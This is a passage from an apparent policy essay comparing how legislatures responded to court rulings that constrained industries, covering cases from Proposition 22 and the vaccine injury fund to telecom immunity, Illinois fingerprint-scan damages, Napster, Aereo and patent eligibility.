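In September 2019 the legislature wrote the test into a statute, AB 5, and extended it to other protections such as unemployment insurance. The statute exempted dozens of occupations, including doctors and hairdressers, but not drivers for the apps. Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash had asked for different treatment, and shortly before the bill passed they each pledged $30 million for a ballot measure. After the law took effect on January 1, 2020, they continued to treat their drivers as independent contractors.

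California's attorney general and three cities sued Uber and Lyft. On August 10, 2020, a San Francisco judge ordered the companies to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. Both warned that they might have to suspend service in the state. An appeals court paused the order on August 20, the day Lyft had planned to shut down, and then upheld it on October 22. The companies had at least 30 more days to comply. On November 3, California's voters approved Proposition 22 with about 59% of the vote.

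The app companies spent just over $200 million on the campaign, then a record for a California ballot measure, while their opponents, mainly labor unions, spent about $20 million. The companies also promoted the measure to drivers and customers through their own apps. Money may not have decided the vote, since many drivers valued choosing their own hours and many customers feared higher prices or losing the service. But only a wealthy industry could have campaigned on that scale, and voters had little chance to hear the opposing case as often.

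Proposition 22 took effect on December 16, 2020. It makes app-based drivers contractors if they can choose when to work, refuse requests and drive for competitors. The companies must guarantee them 120% of the local minimum wage plus a payment per mile, but only for the time between accepting a request and completing it. Drivers who work enough hours get a contribution toward health insurance, and all get insurance against accidents on the job. They do not get overtime, paid sick leave or unemployment insurance. The measure did not apply to earlier work, and a federal appeals court held in 2021 that drivers could still sue over that work under the ABC test.

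Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 under the California constitution, which gives the legislature the power to create a workers' compensation system. A trial judge struck down the measure in August 2021, but an appeals court reinstated most of it in March 2023. On July 25, 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld its treatment of drivers as contractors, holding that voters can also legislate on workers' compensation.

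The legislature has had little room to respond because any amendment to the measure needs a seven-eighths vote of both houses and must further the measure's purpose. But the appeals court removed a clause that would have treated a law on union representation as an amendment. This allowed the state to pass a law in October 2025 that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted the law as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to buy.

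### Who suffered under each limit, and what relief cost

The table measures each limit from the ruling or order that imposed it to the day when the limit ended or changed.

| Limit | Began | Ended or changed | Lasted | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic companies could not test patented drugs | April 23, 1984 | September 24, 1984 | 5 months | Hatch-Waxman Act |
| Farmers could not freely plant engineered sugar beets | August 13, 2010 | February 4, 2011 | Under 6 months | Partial approval by the Department of Agriculture |
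| Satellite customers had to lose distant network channels | May 12, 1998 | November 29, 1999 | 18 months | Satellite act |
| App-based drivers fell under the ABC test | April 30, 2018 | December 16, 2020 | 2 years, 7 months | Proposition 22 |
| Farmers could not plant more engineered alfalfa | March 30, 2007 | January 27, 2011 | 3 years, 10 months | Full approval by the Department of Agriculture |
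| Regional telephone companies needed a judge's permission to enter markets | August 24, 1982 | February 8, 1996 | 13 years, 5 months | Telecommunications Act |

Legislators moved fastest when ordinary people stood to lose something specific. Satellite subscribers were going to lose their network programs on a fixed date, and generic drug companies could argue that patients would pay more for medicine. The alfalfa ban hurt Monsanto and some growers, but farmers could still plant ordinary alfalfa, and other farmers wanted the protection the ban gave them. Telephone customers did not lose a service they already had, and the regional telephone companies were fighting other rich companies.

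The California ruling was meant to help drivers, so the companies could not just present themselves as victims. They told voters that drivers would lose if they became employees, because the companies would need fewer of them and would set their hours. Some drivers agreed, and others campaigned against the measure. The threat to suspend service also gave customers a direct stake in the dispute over drivers' wages.

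Generic companies accepted longer patents for their rivals, satellite companies took on duties to local stations, and the regional telephone companies had to open their networks. The app companies promised their drivers some pay and benefits, but they wrote the terms themselves and paid much less than they would have under the ABC test. The crop provision of 2013 required no concessions from Monsanto in return, and Congress dropped it after six months. The 2023 statute that approved the Mountain Valley Pipeline required none either, and it still stands. But that statute had served its purpose once the company built the pipeline, whereas Congress had to renew the crop provision to keep it in force, and by then its opponents had organized.

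Each of the four successful campaigns sought and won an exception suited to its own industry, not repeal of the court's rule. Patent law still allows very little experimentation for business purposes outside the Hatch-Waxman exemption for regulatory approval, which the Supreme Court extended to medical devices in 1990. The ABC test still governs many other workers in California, and satellite companies still had to prove which homes were unserved. Exceptions were easier to win than repeal because companies and workers outside them had less reason to fight them.

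## When have legislatures shielded an industry from damages?

If a court halts new plantings of an engineered seed, the seed company has no lawful way to carry on. A company that owes damages can pay them and keep selling. If a product injures one customer in 200,000 and each injury costs the maker $1 million in court, damages add $5 to the cost of each unit, and the maker can raise its price, buy insurance or make the product safer.

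Damages begin to work like a ban when nobody can predict them. An insurer that cannot estimate future verdicts may refuse to cover a product, and a company that earns little from the product may drop it rather than risk the rest of its business.

Legislatures can bar future suits, cap what plaintiffs recover, send injured people to a fund instead of a court, or end suits already in progress. Between 1986 and 2024, vaccine makers, aircraft makers, telephone companies and companies that use fingerprint scanners each got one of these protections. Cigarette companies offered to pay hundreds of billions of dollars in exchange for similar protection, but Congress did not grant it.

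### A fund for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s many parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They blamed it for seizures and brain damage. Later research, which juries at the time did not have, mostly failed to support the claim about lasting brain damage. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), suits against DTP makers rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and when it had production problems in 1984 the country ran short.

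Congress had dealt with a similar problem in 1976, when insurers would not cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine. Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. The expected pandemic never came, some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the government spent years and millions of dollars on their claims.

Congress wanted a no-fault system for compensating injuries from childhood vaccines. Vaccine makers, pediatricians, and Dissatisfied Parents Together all supported one. The parents' group represented families who believed the DTP vaccine had hurt their children and found lawsuits slow and uncertain. The negotiations still took more than three years. President Reagan signed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act on November 14, 1986, despite misgivings about the compensation program. Congress passed the tax to pay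 for it a year later, and the program opened in October 1988.

A family files its claim against the secretary of health, and an official called a special master decides it without a jury. A government table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose each must appear. If the child's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Families with other injuries have to prove that the vaccine caused them, but no family has to prove that the maker did anything wrong. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the family's lawyer too, even when the claim fails.

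A tax on each dose funds the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress at first set the tax according to risk, and the original rate for any vaccine containing a whooping cough component was $4.56 a dose, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. The tax replaced the unpredictable cost of damages with a fixed cost that buyers paid.

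A family that rejects the program's decision can sue the maker, but on far fewer grounds. The act bars claims over side effects that the maker could not have avoided. In *Bruesewitz*, the Court read this to bar every claim that a maker should have designed a vaccine more safely. Families can still sue over a badly made batch.

The program's official aims are to secure the supply of vaccines, stabilize their cost and give injured people an accessible forum, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. Special masters and judges have found 12,339 claims eligible for compensation and dismissed 13,166, according to North Dakota State University, and the program has paid about $5.4 billion. The act did not cancel older suits, and families whose children had received a vaccine before October 1988 could choose for a time between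 the program and the courts.

### An age limit on suits over small aircraft

Unlike vaccine makers, American makers of small aircraft sold products that lasted for decades. If a forty-year-old plane crashed, the maker could face a jury over a design from the 1940s, and it was too late to charge the original buyer more. The industry's yearly product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million by the mid-1980s.

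Sales collapsed over the same period. *Remembering GARA* (2024), from the aviation news service AIN, reports that the industry's deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 to about 1,300 in 1993. Cessna stopped building piston-engine planes, and Piper entered bankruptcy in 1991. After almost a decade of lobbying by the manufacturers, President Clinton signed the General Aviation Revitalization Act on August 17, 1994.

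The act bars suits against the maker of an aircraft, or of one of its parts, once 18 years have passed since delivery. It covers planes with fewer than 20 passenger seats that do not fly scheduled services, and it overrides any state law that would allow a later suit. A new part starts its own 18-year clock. AVweb's *GARA*, in an aviation magazine's summary, lists four exceptions:

- The maker knowingly hid safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.
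- The victim was not on board.
- The victim was a patient on board for emergency treatment.
- The maker had given a written warranty.

The act did not affect suits already filed. Someone injured by a defect in a 19-year-old plane could recover nothing from its maker, and the act created no fund to compensate them.

Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, justified the act mainly by the jobs that a national commission on the airline industry had predicted it would bring back. Five months later, AOPA, the main association of private pilots, could trace only one piece of good news directly to the act, Cessna's plan to resume building three of its piston models.

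According to industry figures reported by the aviation journalist Warwick, yearly shipments of piston aircraft rose from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 within a few years, and manufacturers created more than 25,000 jobs. Congress's auditors agreed that manufacturing had recovered sharply but found that the number of active pilots was still falling, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. The strong economy of the late 1990s probably caused part of the recovery. Sales stayed far below their 1979 level even after the suits over old planes ended, so liability cannot have been the only reason for the collapse.

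Much of the liability for accidents also shifted from manufacturers to other aviation businesses, AVweb later reported. A federal appeals court then limited the manufacturers' protection by holding that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so a manufacturer that revises the manual can restart the time limit on lawsuits over that part.

### Immunity for telephone companies

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring Americans' international communications without warrants. The next month the digital-rights group EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers, alleging that the company had given the agency access to their calls and emails. The suit, *Hepting v. AT&T*, sought damages under several statutes. The federal wiretapping law alone allows each victim at least $10,000, so AT&T could have owed at least $10 billion for every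 million customers.

On July 20, 2006, federal judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the suit. The government argued that a trial would expose state secrets, and AT&T argued that it deserved immunity for helping the government. Walker answered that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged surveillance was legal. The ruling only let the customers' case proceed, but more than 40 similar suits were soon pending against telephone companies.

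The Bush administration asked Congress to end the lawsuits against telecom companies over warrantless wiretapping. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that the companies had acted in good faith and worried that without immunity they might refuse to help with lawful surveillance later. Congress granted the immunity in section 802 of the FISA Amendments Act, enacted on July 10, 2008, just under two years after Walker's ruling. Barack Obama, then a senator running for president, had opposed the immunity but changed his mind shortly before the vote, according to Techdirt's *Retroactive Immunity From The Gov't For Warrantless Wiretapping Deemed Constitutional*.

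Section 802 largely leaves the decision to the attorney general, who can certify either that a company helped the government under a court order, a national security letter or an official directive authorized by the president, or that it gave no help. The judge may examine the evidence in secret, and must dismiss the suit if substantial evidence supports the certificate. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed such a certificate for AT&T (Willamette Law Online, 2011). Nobody has to reveal which ground applied, so the customers could lose without learning whether AT&T had done what they alleged.

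The customers challenged the immunity itself. EFF's *Hepting petition for certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, argued that Congress had written new legal standards but left the attorney general to decide whether they would replace the old law in each case. In EFF's view, this handed Congress's power to decide what the law is to a member of the same administration that ran the surveillance.

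The courts disagreed. Judge Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009 in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011. It found no violation of due process or the separation of powers, according to Justia's summary of *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Future plaintiffs whose pending claims Congress eliminates will have to distinguish this ruling.

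On the same day, the Ninth Circuit let a separate suit by the customers against the NSA go forward, Lawfare reported. Supporters of immunity could say that people still had a remedy against the party most responsible. But that suit ended in 2022, when the Supreme Court refused to revive it. No court had decided whether the program was legal, and the customers received nothing.

### Fingerprint scans in Illinois

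A 2008 Illinois law requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue without showing any further harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. The law produced few suits at first. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), the National Association of Manufacturers and other business groups counted more than 1,700 class actions since 2019 and over $1 billion in settlements. Many of the suits involved employees who clocked in with a fingerprint.

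White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan a finger to open their computers and pay records. A former manager, Latrina Cothron, sued for herself and other workers. The central question was whether each scan counted as a separate violation. If it did, a worker who scanned a finger four times a day, or about 1,000 times a year, could claim $1 million for a single year, even at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation.

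On February 17, 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that its 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion (Wolak and Martinez, *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*). The dissenters thought that a worker loses control of a fingerprint only once, and that the majority's rule would reward people for waiting to sue. The majority answered that the statute was clear, and that judges have discretion over damages, so White Castle would not necessarily owe $17 billion. It suggested that legislators "make clear" what they intended, and the Legislative Reference Bureau passed this suggestion on to them in its *2023 Case Report*.

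Illinois legislators introduced a bill almost a year after *Cothron*, and the governor signed it about six months later, on August 2, 2024. It passed the Senate 46 to 13 and the House 81 to 30, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2979* (2024). FastDemocracy's *BIPA-PROCEDURE-DAMAGES* (2024), a record of the bill, shows a lobbyist for TechNet, a technology trade group, among the bill's supporters.

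The amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, entitles a person to "at most, one recovery" when a company repeatedly collects their fingerprint by the same method. A similar limit applies when the company repeatedly sends the data to the same recipient. It did not change the duty to get consent or the damages of $1,000 and $5,000. If White Castle's workers could each claim once for collection and once for disclosure at the highest rate, the total would be $95 million, less than 1% of the company's earlier estimate.

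The legislature did not say whether the new limit applied to pending suits. Several federal trial judges held that it did not, but on April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. Illinois applies changes in procedure or remedies to pending cases, but not changes in substantive rights. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) gives the court's two main reasons for treating the limit as a change in remedies. The legislature had amended the section on damages but not the section on what companies must do. Plaintiffs had also never had a right to a particular sum, because judges had always been free to award less.

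State courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit's reading of Illinois law. As of early May, no Illinois appeals court had decided whether the BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) still expected the Seventh Circuit's ruling to lower settlements.

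Large suits have continued. On September 30, 2026, the Seventh Circuit let truck drivers pursue Union Pacific over fingerprint scans. The railroad had relied on an exemption for government contractors, but the court held that the exemption covers only what a contractor does in the course of its government work (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds*). Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). That sum equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people, so a limit of one award per person protects a company with millions of users much less than it protects an employer.

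### The cigarette companies' failed bargain

By 1997 smokers had been suing cigarette companies for more than 40 years without collecting any damages. The companies were more afraid of the states, about 40 of which were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Internal documents leaked in 1994 had shown that the companies had long known more about nicotine and disease than they admitted.

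On June 20, 1997, the tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a proposed settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return, the state suits and all class actions would end, smokers could not win punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly cap would limit the companies' payments on other judgments. The attorneys general could give up only their own states' claims, so the companies needed Congress to bind everyone else.

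Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the proposal raised the companies' payments to about $516 billion, and in April 1998 the companies withdrew their support. In May the Senate voted to remove the bill's limit on what the companies would pay each year in lawsuits. The companies spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax increase. On June 17 the bill's supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

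On November 23, 1998, the tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. They had already promised about $40 billion to the other four. The total was about two-thirds of what they had offered the year before, in return for roughly half of the legal protection they had wanted. The states dropped their suits, but smokers could still sue, including through class actions and for punitive damages. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes in 2009, it stated that the law did not affect the companies' liability in such suits.

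### What separated the cigarette companies from the rest

| Industry | Threat to supply | Government's part | What victims could still get | Pending suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, 1986 | Two of three DTP makers had left | Recommended the vaccines | Payment from a fund | Continued |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Cessna had stopped making piston planes | Certified the designs | Nothing from the maker after 18 years, with exceptions | Continued |
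| Telephone companies, 2008 | Companies might refuse future requests | Ran the surveillance | A suit against the government, which failed | Ended |
| Fingerprint scans, 2024 | Employers predicted bankruptcies | Little | One award per person | Covered, according to a federal court |
| Cigarettes, 1998 (failed) | Few legislators feared it | Was suing the companies | Payments under a yearly cap | State suits and class actions would have ended |

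In these cases, the best-supported explanation for a shield is a threat to supply. Vaccine and aircraft makers had already closed production lines, which persuades legislators more than a prediction does. The threat was weaker in Illinois, where business groups wrote in their brief that companies had solved the problem by getting consent or giving up the scanners. But employers there were asking for less, since their workers kept the right to sue. A cigarette shortage was little threat to senators who wanted fewer people to smoke.

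The telephone companies got the most complete shield of the five industries, one that ended pending suits without compensation. This was probably because they had allegedly broken the law at the government's request, and the government had its own reasons to avoid a trial. None of the other four was in that position, so government complicity cannot explain why they succeeded.

Offering injured people another route to compensation had a limited effect on whether an industry won protection. The cigarette companies offered far more money than anyone else and failed to win it, while aircraft makers offered injured people nothing and succeeded. The vaccine fund did help, because it won over the parents, who would otherwise have been the bill's most sympathetic opponents.

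Public anger hurt the cigarette companies because it made each concession to them harder for senators to defend. But many people were also angry about the surveillance, and in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, despite strong opposition and without creating a fund. Anger over concealment, which the cigarette companies were accused of, may be harder to overcome. The aircraft act denies protection to a maker that hid safety information from its regulator, and the vaccine act lets juries award punitive damages against one that did. Drafters of AI liability bills could copy these provisions.

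Anger was only part of the reason the bill failed. The companies themselves campaigned against it once it would cost them more and protect them less. They could do without it because smokers rarely won in court and the states were willing to settle without Congress. Lederle, which estimated the claims against it at 200 times its vaccine sales, had no comparable alternative.

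## Which court limits held despite industry pressure?

The cigarette companies could stay in business without the bill they lost in Congress. Losing in court put Napster and Aereo out of business before they could win a change in the law. Drug companies and natural gas producers had the money and time to lobby for decades, but their opponents were strong enough to stop a bill.

### Napster and its successors

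Napster, which launched in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Its central server kept an index of each user's music files. When someone searched for a song, the program connected their computer to one that had it, and the file passed directly between them. Napster never stored the songs, but Rosenblatt and Singer think the central server was the main technical reason it lost in court.

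Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld an injunction against Napster for contributory infringement, because it had knowingly helped its users infringe, and for vicarious infringement, because it had profited from infringement it had the power to supervise. The Betamax ruling did not help Napster, because a Betamax owner taped a program to watch later, while a Napster user offered copies to everyone else on the network. Napster switched off its service that July and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

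In April 2001 Napster's chief executive, Hank Barry, had urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to create a compulsory license for music on the internet. Napster claimed tens of millions of users, far more than the million or so satellite customers whose channels Congress had protected in 1999. But unlike the satellite customers, who were losing a service they paid for, Napster's users were losing free copies of songs whose owners objected. Samuelson notes that a proposal to legalize noncommercial file sharing in exchange for a levy also failed.

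MP3.com also failed, despite having more money and a more sympathetic case. Its 1999 public offering raised over $370 million, then a record for a technology company. Customers could stream an album only after showing they owned the CD. A federal judge found the company liable in 2000, and a House bill to legalize the service did not pass.

The next file-sharing programs had no central server, so only the users' own machines held information about who had which song. This design protected the makers of one such program, Grokster, in the lower courts, where they won in 2003 and 2004. The copyright owners then turned to Congress. Senator Hatch introduced a bill in 2004 to make companies liable for inducing infringement, but technology companies stopped it because they feared it would cover ordinary devices. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court gave the copyright owners much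 the same rule, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product and encourages people to infringe with it. Grokster's advertising and internal messages showed that it had encouraged infringement.

Most of the remaining services closed after the record companies sent them warning letters. LimeWire kept going until a judge shut it down in October 2010, and it later agreed to pay $105 million. By then people could get music files legally. Record sales had fallen steeply after 1999, and in 2003 the major labels let Apple sell their songs for 99 cents each. Once licensed shops existed, the file-sharing companies could no longer tell legislators that the public had no other way to get music online.

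In 2026 the Supreme Court weakened part of the *Napster* ruling by deciding in favor of the internet provider Cox. The decision undercuts the first ground against Napster, which depended on what the company knew. A court might still find that Napster had tailored its service to infringement, and *Cox* left the second ground and the rule in *Grokster* in place. The limit held for 25 years before an established internet provider, not a file-sharing company, persuaded the justices to loosen it.

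### Aereo asks for cable's license

Aereo, a start-up that opened in New York in 2012, rented customers tiny television antennas, thousands of which it kept in a warehouse. When a customer chose a program, Aereo assigned that person an antenna, made a separate copy of the broadcast and streamed it over the internet a few seconds behind the live signal. Aereo paid broadcasters nothing. Its lawyers argued that each stream went to one person from that person's own copy, so Aereo was not performing the program to the public.

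Lower courts in New York sided with Aereo, but in June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3. Justice Breyer compared Aereo to the cable companies that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976, and thought viewers would not notice any difference from its arrangement of antennas. Justice Scalia, dissenting, suspected that Aereo had found a loophole but thought Congress, rather than the Court, should close it.

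Aereo then argued that if it resembled a cable system, as the majority had said, it should have the cable industry's compulsory license under section 111. The Copyright Office told the company in July that it did not regard internet services as covered. Aereo asked its customers to write to their representatives, but Congress never voted on a bill to rescue it. In October a federal judge held that resembling a cable system did not make Aereo one, and banned it from streaming programs while they were still on the air. Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November, five months after the Supreme Court's decision. In December the FCC proposed giving some online services the same access to broadcast channels as cable companies, but it never adopted the rule.

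After June 2014, broadcasters had no reason to bargain. They did not need a statute, unlike the program owners who had lost to cable in court, and a new license for internet services would have threatened the fees they collected from cable and satellite companies.

Napster and Aereo were also too small to survive a loss in court. Aereo had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013 and raised about $100 million in total. Uber, Lyft and their allies spent twice that on Proposition 22, and they were still operating when Californians voted. If Aereo could have kept streaming during its appeals and the FCC's review, it might have built a following that legislators noticed.

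### Google and the unclaimed books

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners. Authors and publishers sued the next year, but the company was never in danger of closing. In 2008 the two sides agreed on a settlement that would have gone far beyond the lawsuit. Google would have paid $60 for each book it had scanned and won the right to sell access to whole books, sharing the revenue with the copyright owners. Because the case was a class action, the deal would have covered every owner who did not opt out, including those nobody could find.

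Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit concerned scanning and short extracts, and that a class action should not license an entirely different business. In his view, the deal would also have rewarded Google for copying books without permission and given it control over unclaimed books that no competitor could match. Amazon, Microsoft and the Justice Department had objected. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do with books whose copyright owners could not be found.

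Congress had already considered bills in 2006 and 2008 that would have limited what copyright owners could collect from someone who had searched diligently for them before using a work. The Senate passed the second bill unanimously, but the House never voted on it. Photographers and illustrators had fought both bills because pictures often circulate without their makers' names, so an honest search could easily fail.

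Google then won the original lawsuit when Chin ruled in 2013 that scanning the books for a search engine was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The appeals court's ruling covered searching the text and showing snippets of about an eighth of a page, but it did not let Google sell the books. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective license for large digital libraries, and Samuelson reports that the overwhelming majority of responses were negative.

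More than 15 years after Chin's ruling, Google still cannot sell most of the unclaimed books. This is weak evidence that a court can restrain a rich company that fights back, because Google had little reason to fight. Fair use allowed its search tool, and selling old books would probably have earned it far less. The main losers were readers and libraries, who had no comparable lobbying budget.

### Drug companies against technology companies

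Between 2012 and 2014 the Supreme Court made three kinds of invention much harder to patent. The rulings took away companies' power to stop others from copying these inventions, though companies could still sell them. For an industry that depends on patents, that loss can matter as much as a sales ban.

A patent can cover any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or substance, but courts have long refused patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a patent on a method for setting drug doses. A doctor measured a chemical that the patient's body produced from the drug, then compared the result with levels known to be too low or too high. The Court first asked whether the patent covered a law of nature, and found that it did because the link between the chemical and the right dose was natural.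 It then asked whether the patent added anything inventive, and held the patent invalid because measuring the chemical was routine.

*Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) concerned two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which mutations can signal a high risk of breast cancer. Myriad had located and isolated the genes. The Court held that isolating a gene does not make it an invention, though a version modified in a laboratory can be patentable. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Court applied the two questions from *Mayo* to a computerized way of reducing the risk that one party to a trade would fail to pay. It held that the underlying idea was abstract and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

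*Alice* helped many software companies, which face suits from firms that buy patents to sue over them. A defendant can now ask a judge to throw out a vague patent before the expensive part of the case begins. RPX's *New Patent Eligibility Legislation Seeks to Resolve Uncertainty* (2022) calls the ruling a popular defensive tool. Lee (2026), who represents a trade group of technology companies, told the Senate that such suits had cost businesses nearly $30 billion a year before *Alice*.

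Drug and diagnostics companies wanted the rulings reversed. The USPTO collected 141 comments for Congress and reported in *Patent eligible subject matter* (2022) that the critics included many life-science companies, while the supporters tended to be companies facing suits over broad software patents. Some start-ups also disliked the rulings, and some patient groups wanted to keep them because the rulings make medical tests easier to get.

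Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, published a draft bill in 2019 and heard 45 witnesses over three days. They invited large technology companies individually, but the companies sent a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Intel (IPWatchdog's *Gene Patent/Drug Pricing Concerns and Unintended Consequences Dominate Second Senate Hearing* (2019)). Most witnesses favored a change, but the draft failed. Tillis said the process "stalled because stakeholders refused to compromise" (IPWatchdog's *Senator Thom Tillis* (2020)).

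Tillis introduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in 2022, and he and Coons sponsored revised versions in 2023 and 2025. The current version would replace the exceptions judges created with a short list of exclusions, including mathematical formulas on their own, mental processes and business methods. Its sponsors have changed it to win over opponents. Under the 2022 version, isolating a human gene would have been enough to make it patentable. The 2025 version removed that rule, but a gene would still qualify if someone had "purified" or "enriched" it.

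Debra Leonard, a pathologist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 14, 2026 that doctors can now choose among 284 tests of the BRCA genes, where Myriad was once the only provider and charged about $4,000 (A&O Shearman, *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act*, 2026). Before *Myriad*, she had received letters demanding license fees for tests. Andrei Iancu, a former head of the Patent Office, replied that investment in diagnostics had fallen by more than $9 billion after *Mayo*. Both may be right, because patents raise the price of existing tests and can also pay for the development of new ones.

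The two sides also disputed whether judges could apply the rulings consistently. Lee cited a study in which the Federal Circuit upheld 85% of trial courts' patent eligibility decisions. Coons replied that the decisions had been "consistently bad" (IPWatchdog's *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (2026)). A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. By 2021, all twelve of the Federal Circuit's active judges had criticized the law as incoherent, but the Supreme Court has declined several requests to clarify it.

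The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, said in July that members had not reached a consensus. Donaldson considered the next Congress a more realistic target (*Is the 4th Time a Charm?*, 2026), and *PERA* (Crane, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal on November 19. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Tillis is retiring. *Mayo* has now stood for more than 14 years.

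Both sides needed something from Congress when it passed the generic drug law in 1984. This time, the large technology companies already have what they want from *Alice*, which helps explain the delay. Drug companies cannot easily offer them something in return for their support, and a bill limited to medicine would still face opposition from laboratories and patient groups. Donaldson reports that Tillis warned at a hearing in May 2026 that letting courts rule first on AI training could leave Congress with the same problem in copyright that it has in patent law.

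### The gas producers' vetoed bill

Natural gas producers came much closer to an early override than drug companies have. They lost in the Supreme Court in June 1954, and by February 1956 both houses of Congress had passed a bill to free them from the ruling.

A 1938 law let the Federal Power Commission set the prices that interstate pipelines charged. Phillips Petroleum sold gas from its fields in the Southwest to such pipelines but did not run one itself, and the commission concluded that it had no power over Phillips's prices. Wisconsin, whose residents paid for the gas, challenged that decision in court. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Wisconsin* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the law covered a producer's sales to interstate pipelines. The commission now had to regulate the prices of thousands of producers. Gas that never left the state that produced it remained outside federal control.

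The producers had the support of the two Texans who led Congress, House Speaker Sam Rayburn and Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson. President Truman had vetoed a similar bill in 1950, before the ruling, but Eisenhower supported the producers' aims. The House passed the new bill on July 28, 1955 by 209 votes to 203, according to the Texas Observer (1960). The vote was close because cities and northern states that bought gas opposed the bill. A New York congressman said it would have raised his area's gas costs by $1 million a month.

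Shortly before the Senate voted, Francis Case, a Republican from South Dakota, told his colleagues that a lawyer interested in the bill had offered him a $2,500 campaign contribution. The lawyer worked for the Superior Oil Company of California. The Senate passed the bill anyway on February 6, 1956, by 53 votes to 38. Eisenhower vetoed it on February 17. He wrote in his veto message (Congressional Record, 1956) that he agreed with the bill's basic objectives, but that a few people in the industry had acted in a way "so arrogant" that it might make Americans doubt the integrity of their government. He asked for a new bill that would also protect consumers' right to fair prices.

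According to Time's *The Gas Blast*, the Treasury secretary urged Eisenhower to sign the bill before Case spoke, then argued for a veto afterward. Without the $2,500, the rule in *Phillips* would probably have lasted about 20 months. Rayburn and Johnson had no hope of getting the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto. In 1958 another gas bill collapsed after a similar scandal, this time over a Republican fundraising dinner in Texas that had reportedly raised $100,000.

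Bad luck and clumsy lobbying explain those two failures better than they explain why price control lasted another twenty years. Gas consumers and the officials they elected opposed decontrol, and for a long time price control served them well. But low prices discouraged drilling, and because the commission limited only interstate prices, producers had a growing incentive to sell their gas within the state where they produced it. Consumers did not feel these effects at first. Households that already had gas kept getting it cheaply, but new customers in other states often could not get any, and there were shortages in the winters of the mid-1970s.

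Congress responded with the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which gave producers only part of what they wanted. It let prices rise and scheduled controls on much newly discovered gas to end in 1985, but it also extended federal price control to gas sold within the producing states, which *Phillips* had left alone. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Focus on Gas Reliability* reports that the act sorted gas into 26 price categories. Prices fell when the controls ended in 1985, though consumers had expected them to jump. That gave Congress the confidence to repeal the remaining controls in 1989, and the last ones ended on January 1, 1993, more than 38 years after the ruling.

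## How often do legislatures overturn courts, and what made the difference?

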